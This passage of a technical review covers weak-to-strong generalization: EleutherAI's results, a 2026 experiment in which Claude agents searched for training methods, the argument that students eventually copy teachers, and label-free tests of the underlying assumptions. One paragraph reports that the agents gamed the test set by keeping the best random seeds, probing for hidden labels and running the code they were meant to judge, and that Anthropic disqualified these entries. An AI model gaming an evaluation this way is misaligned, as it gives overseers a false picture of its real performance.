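These scores aren't directly comparable. EleutherAI calculated PGR from the area under the ROC curve rather than from accuracy. This area measures how well a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Both EleutherAI and Goel and colleagues also used the confidence loss in their main runs.

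Wen and colleagues scored only 0.23 on chat preferences, even with the best of four methods. This resembles the low 2023 result on reward modelling, so the difficulty with preference data wasn't limited to OpenAI's models or its private dataset.

EleutherAI's student had 16 times as many parameters as its teacher. That is a 256-fold difference in compute under the group's rough rule that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The 2023 models spanned a ten-million-fold range in compute. The 2023 results predicted that the confidence loss would have only a small effect at a gap the size of EleutherAI's, which is roughly what the group found. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference.

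Most of EleutherAI's other attempts to improve on the standard method failed. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. Neither penalising uncertain predictions nor training only on examples where the student was unsure was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

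EleutherAI suggests that the basic method may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. But later methods did much better on the chat-preference data, so this can't be true of every task.

### Claude's search for better methods

Most of that improvement came from the 2026 experiment introduced in the first section, which reached a PGR of 0.97. Its nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues allowed the agents to use any method that drew out the student's abilities, whether or not it relied on generalisation from weak labels. The experiment's PGR therefore doesn't measure how much the student learned from its teacher.

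Several of the agents' methods combine ideas from semi-supervised learning:

| Method | PGR | Related idea |
|---|---|---|
| Find a direction in the student's internal activity that gives consistent judgements when two answers swap places; favour weak labels that agree with it; then train for the same consistency | 0.93 | Robustness |
| Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example; combine its label with the student's own guess; retrain and repeat | 0.78 | Self-training |
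| Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representation and neighbouring labels | 0.75 | Cluster assumption |
| Train first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them | 0.68 | Confidence filtering |

In the first method, much of the student's performance comes from its own representation. The weak labels determine which end of the direction means "better" and are used for a first round of training.

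EleutherAI's unsuccessful neighbour filter removed about a tenth of the data, while Claude's method removed half and combined neighbours with three other signals. Claude also chose its methods by their test scores, so a successful method doesn't confirm the theory it resembles.

Unlimited submissions let agents use test-set scores to guide their search. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries, but because of this problem, tests on new data are more informative than the headline score.

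The agents' best method transferred to both mathematics and coding. Their second-best reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. This second method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used the second method in the table and improved the score by only 0.5 points. Sonnet's initial preferences between the two answers in each pair were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. Both failures fit the theory of self-training, in which even a larger student can improve the labels only if its initial guesses are good enough.

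Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 design safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within 60 hours, this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet developed methods and tested them against benchmarks rather than supplying weak labels for Opus to imitate, so the result isn't evidence about weak-to-strong generalization at that scale.

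### Must the gains disappear for a strong enough student?

According to an argument from alignment discussions on the forum LessWrong, weak-to-strong gains must eventually disappear. A large model can presumably represent anything a small model can, including the small model's mistakes. Given enough of the small model's labels, the large model would fit them best by copying the small model. The gains seen so far would then exist only because students are too weak, or have too few labels, to copy the teacher accurately.

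The argument combines two limits, more labels and a stronger student. EleutherAI offers a way to separate their effects by treating training as a process that weighs prior belief against evidence. A stronger student starts with a stronger prior for the correct answers, but more labels give stronger evidence for the teacher's rules.

Take a teacher with 30% errors and two explanations of its labels. In one, the labels are the correct answers with random errors. In the other, they are exactly what this teacher would say. The second explanation predicts each label perfectly, and each one adds on average

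$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx0.88\text{ bits}$$

of evidence in its favour. Let $K$ be the number of extra bits the student needs to describe the teacher's exact behaviour rather than the correct answers. Copying becomes the better explanation after about $K/0.88$ labels. That is about 11,000 labels if $K$ is 10,000, and 1.1 million if $K$ is a million.

For any fixed $K$, a student trained on enough labels will copy its teacher. As the student gets stronger, $K$ can shrink because the student gets better at predicting its teacher, or grow because the student mainly gets better at the task, which makes the correct answers easier to describe. Finetuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows why the argument that the student will copy its teacher is stronger for unlimited labels than for unlimited student ability.

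Busbridge and colleagues tested the first limit. They trained language models from scratch on a smaller teacher's next-token predictions, using 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Larger students outperformed the teacher only over part of this range. With enough data, their loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's, as the argument predicts.

Those students were not pretrained, so they had no initial bias toward correct answers over the teacher's. They also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information about its behaviour than yes-or-no labels do. In ordinary weak-to-strong training, where the student is pretrained, it could take much longer to copy the teacher.

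Evidence on the second limit is mixed. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) kept training at 50 billion tokens for both teacher and student and varied their sizes. Distillation from any smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, and larger students generally had more trouble with this. Yet smaller teachers still improved students' predictions on unfamiliar text and their accuracy on other tasks.

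In the 2023 language experiments, stronger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes and recovered more of the gap across the whole range of sizes. Larger chess students recovered less of the gap, but they also agreed with the teacher less, so their results don't show the kind of failure the argument predicts.

A student might still reach that point suddenly if its pretraining made the teacher easy to predict. Enough pretraining text from the teacher, or from models like it, would lower $K$. This is already normal for human teachers, because people wrote most of the text that language models are pretrained on.

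## Testing the assumptions without correct labels

Every theory of weak-to-strong gains depends on some fact about the teacher's mistakes, such as whether the mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours or whether the mistakes follow a pattern the student can represent. A developer who has only weak labels doesn't know which are wrong, so these conditions are hard to check before training. Researchers have measured some of them on datasets with correct labels, and have proposed several signals that don't require correct labels.

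### Estimating expansion

The expansion constant $c$ is a worst case over sets of examples. Checking every possible set is a coNP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Lang and colleagues avoid this because their theorems only need expansion for sets that some available student could produce, such as the examples it gets right or the examples it gets wrong. To estimate $c$ for label correction within one class, they proceed roughly as follows:

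1. Use correct labels to separate the teacher's right labels from its wrong ones.
2. For each wrongly labelled example, generate a neighbour that the teacher labels correctly.
3. Train a student on a sample of weak labels. Divide the share of these neighbours that it gets right by the share of correctly labelled examples that it gets right.
4. Repeat with other training samples and keep the smallest ratio.

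The neighbours must be generated because even a large dataset may not contain two reviews that paraphrase each other. A paraphrasing model first rewrote each film review without using "incredible" or "horrible". GPT-4 then rephrased one sentence to include whichever of the two words matched the review's true label.

Suppose one student is right on 95% of the correctly labelled examples and 76% of the generated neighbours, a ratio of 0.80, and a second student is right on 90% and 63%, a ratio of 0.70. The estimate of $c$ is then 0.70, the lower of the two ratios.

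This estimate can be too low because it uses only one generated neighbour per example, which can miss part of a set's neighbourhood. It can also be too high, because the search for the set that expands least is heuristic and covered only five training runs, which may all have missed that set.

Lang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples. With high probability, the true expansion falls below the worst ratio in the sample by no more than a margin that grows with the complexity of the student class and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For a linear student, complexity is roughly the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a student with 1,000 features would need about 100,000 wrongly labelled examples for a margin of 0.1. The guarantee also holds only if the search has found the worst ratio in the sample, and a heuristic search may miss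 it.

Anyone with that many correct labels could directly measure whether the student is better than its teacher. So Lang and colleagues offer the procedure to test whether their assumptions hold on real data, not to decide whether to train.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai prove that no procedure can always predict the gain using only unlabelled data and weak labels. Their example uses three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1. The teacher predicts $2u+z+v$. The student can represent any combination of $u$ and $z$ but can't represent $v$, so it learns $2u+z$.

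The correct answer is $\tfrac12u+v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12u-v$ in the other. The inputs, the teacher's predictions and the student's predictions are identical in both worlds. Because the coins are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference between prediction and truth:

| | Truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher minus truth | $1.5u+z$ | $2.5u+z+2v$ |
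| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | $1.5u+z-v$ | $2.5u+z+v$ |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

The student drops the teacher's $v$ term in both worlds. This does harm in the first world, where the term was correct, and helps in the second, where it had the wrong sign. With clean labels, the student would have an error of 1 in either world.

Neither unlimited unlabelled data nor more students trained on the weak labels would help, because every result would be the same in both worlds. Any method of predicting whether the student will gain must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

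This example has two weaknesses. Always predicting zero would give an error of only 1.25, which is lower than the teacher's error in both worlds. Knowing the teacher's accuracy would also reveal which world is real. Li and Cai's second example removes both problems. The truth is $u+v+2z$ in the first world and $u+v-2z$ in the second, and the teacher is the best possible fit that uses only $u$, so it predicts $u$. Its error is 5 in both worlds, compared with 6 for predicting zero. The student can represent only multiples of $u-v+2z$. After training on the teacher's labels, its error is 4.83 in the first world and 7.5 in the second. So even a developer who knows that the teacher was trained correctly, and exactly how accurate it is, can't tell whether the student will improve on it.

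An assumption about the student can resolve the question. If the student can represent the truth, the gain equals the misfit, which can be measured without clean labels. It can also be enough to assume that $A$, the student's error after training on clean labels, is less than a quarter of the misfit. By the formula in the section on misfit, the gain differs from the misfit by at most $2\sqrt{A\times\text{misfit}}$, so under this assumption the gain must be positive. In the first example, $A$ and the misfit are both 1, so the gain can range from −1 to 3, and the two worlds are at the ends of that range.

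Even when the student's gain is known, it can be impossible to choose between teachers. Li and Cai add a second teacher that predicts $-2u+z-v$ and consider two possible truths, $\tfrac12u$ and $-\tfrac12u$. The student can represent both, and its gain over any mixture of the two teachers is known. But the best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 under one truth and 3/8 under the other.

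### What clean labels add

The gain depends on the truth $f$ through a single average. If the teacher predicts $g$ and the student $s$, then

$$\text{gain}=\text{average of }g^2-\text{average of }s^2-2\times\text{average of }f\,(g-s).$$

We can estimate the first two averages from unlabelled data alone, and the third from a sample of clean labels. In the first example, $g-s$ equals $v$. The product $fv$ is 0.5 or 1.5 in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second, so one noiseless clean label is enough to tell the worlds apart.

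Real problems have more than two candidate truths, so the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gain to be detected. If the product $f(g-s)$ typically varies by about 1, Li and Cai's bound requires about 120 clean labels to estimate the gain to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to estimate it to within 0.1. With ten teachers, about 4,800 labels give the same precision for every weighted average of them at once, including one chosen using the same labels. In simulations of a related task, identifying the signs of several gains, this kind of bound required 1.5 to 4 times as many labels as necessary.

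A small set of clean labels may be more useful for weighting several teachers than for training the student directly. With $m$ teachers and $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most about $(m-1)/n$ if the squared labels average no more than 1. For five teachers and 100 labels, that is 0.04. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, but the extra error from training the student directly on clean labels does. With enough clean labels, direct training is better, because even the best mixture of teachers usually leaves some error that better weights can't remove.

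Binary classification allows a simpler test once the student has been trained. Only the examples on which student and teacher disagree affect the gain. If the student is right in 60% of disagreements, clean labels for 150 randomly chosen disagreements will show that the student is more accurate with a probability of at least 95%, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the two models disagree on 15% of examples, a random sample of all examples would need about 1,000 clean labels to include 150 disagreements.

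All these figures assume that the clean labels come from a random sample of the examples that matter. A group that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random labels. Li and Cai show that, for this reason, two problems with the same overall error statistics can need exponentially different numbers of clean labels.

### Signals that need no clean labels

**Misfit** is a good guide if the student can closely represent the truth. The two worlds both have a misfit of 1, but their results are opposite. A large misfit can also mean that the student is too limited to learn what the teacher got right, as happened when Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of the strong and weak networks. Without clean labels, a developer has to assume that the student's representation is good enough.

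**Agreement** between student and teacher limits how much accuracy can change. If they disagree on 10% of examples, their accuracies can't differ by more than 10 points. Near-perfect agreement therefore rules out a large gain, but low agreement doesn't establish one, because the student must also be right in most of the disagreements. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, for example, larger students agreed less with their teachers yet recovered less of the gap.

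Agreement is more informative with three or more models whose errors are independent. If three such models are equally accurate and each pair agrees on 68% of two-way questions, each model must be right on either 80% or 20% of them. But if all three made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and this calculation would put their accuracy at 100%, whatever their true accuracy.

Li and Cai show that when a student learns from several teachers, each teacher's errors must be unrelated to the predictions of students trained on the other teachers, not just to the other teachers' errors. Unlabelled data then determine the best weights except for one unknown number, which a few clean labels can supply. Whether the student will outperform its teachers remains unknown.

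**Comparing representations** lets us rank teachers before training the student. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the expression $P_s(I-P_w)$ to pick out the teacher's mistakes that reach the student. Applying it to the correct labels would give the student's shortfall from its ceiling. Without those labels, the paper scores each teacher by the largest value that any labelling of the same size could produce. A low score means the student can express little that the teacher can't.

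The paper tested the measure by keeping the student fixed and changing the teacher:

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three sets of molecular properties | Final layer only |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Final layer only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

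The score correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. Among the smaller language-model teachers, it remained a good predictor of how well the student would do, even though the dimension of the teacher's internal activity was a poor one.

These results are the best evidence so far for a predictor that needs no labels, but they concern the student's error rather than its gain over the teacher. A better teacher usually produces a better student, so the score could rank teachers well without showing whether any student improves on its own teacher. The method also has two settings, which determine which parts of a representation to keep and how strongly to regularise. Tuning them to improve the correlation would require clean labels.

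The score is based on the worst possible labelling, so it can miss differences that depend on the actual one. In Li and Cai's second example, a second teacher uses only $v$. Both teachers score about 0.91 in both worlds. In each world, the student's error is 4.83 with one teacher and 7.5 with the other, but the better teacher in one world is the worse teacher in the other.

**Early stopping against weak labels** ends training when the student best matches held-out labels from the teacher. This works if the student's remaining errors come from memorising particular training examples, since they then lower its agreement on new ones. It fails if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn. Take a teacher with 30% errors, and measure the student twice:

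| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's right answers reproduced | 93% | 97% |
| Teacher's wrong answers reproduced | 40% | 70% |
| Agreement with the teacher | 77.1% | 88.9% |
| Student's accuracy | 83.1% | 76.9% |

The later version scores higher than the earlier one on weak labels but lower on clean labels. In the language experiments by Burns and colleagues, using weak labels rather than clean ones to decide when to stop training lowered PGR by 10 points.

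### When clean labels cover only the easier cases

When people can't reliably answer the hardest questions, developers will have clean labels only for easier ones and can measure the student's gain only on questions of that kind. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, and the student is 10 points more accurate than its teacher on those but 20 points less accurate on the rest. The clean labels will cover only the questions where the student does better, although it is 2 points less accurate than its teacher overall. More labels for easy questions would only make the estimate of the 10-point gain more precise. Li and Cai's problem still applies fully if two possible sets of correct answers match on every easy question and differ on the hard ones.

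Methods that learn which labels to trust, such as the filter in *Trust Functions*, face the same difficulty because they need correct labels to learn from. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a model to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If the model predicts that it does, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a weak label smoothed using related examples. The predictor learns from questions with correct answers, and the paper calls the predictor's ability to generalise from easy questions to hard ones crucial. The method therefore replaces an assumption about how the student generalises with one about how the predictor generalises.

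Developers can partly test such an assumption by setting aside the hardest questions that still have clean labels, choosing the method and stopping point using only easier ones, and then checking whether the gain holds on the hard ones. An average score isn't enough, because in the chess experiments, models trained on easy puzzles did well overall but no better than untrained models on the hardest puzzles. A good result on moderately hard questions makes success on harder ones more plausible, but the method may still fail on questions too hard for people to check.

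The choice of method can also depend on correct labels. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. They allowed this for scientific purposes but note that correct labels won't exist for tasks that people can't evaluate.

Agreement between the student and its teacher on hard questions limits how much accuracy the student can lose there. If the student gains 10 points over its teacher on the easy 60% of questions and disagrees with it on 10% of the hard ones, the easy questions add 6 points to its overall accuracy and the hard ones can remove at most 4. Developers can then conclude that the student is better overall without having correct labels for the hard questions. If it disagrees on 30% of them, the possible loss is 12 points, and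 an overall improvement is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee therefore holds only when the student mostly repeats its teacher's answers on hard questions, where developers most need it to do better.
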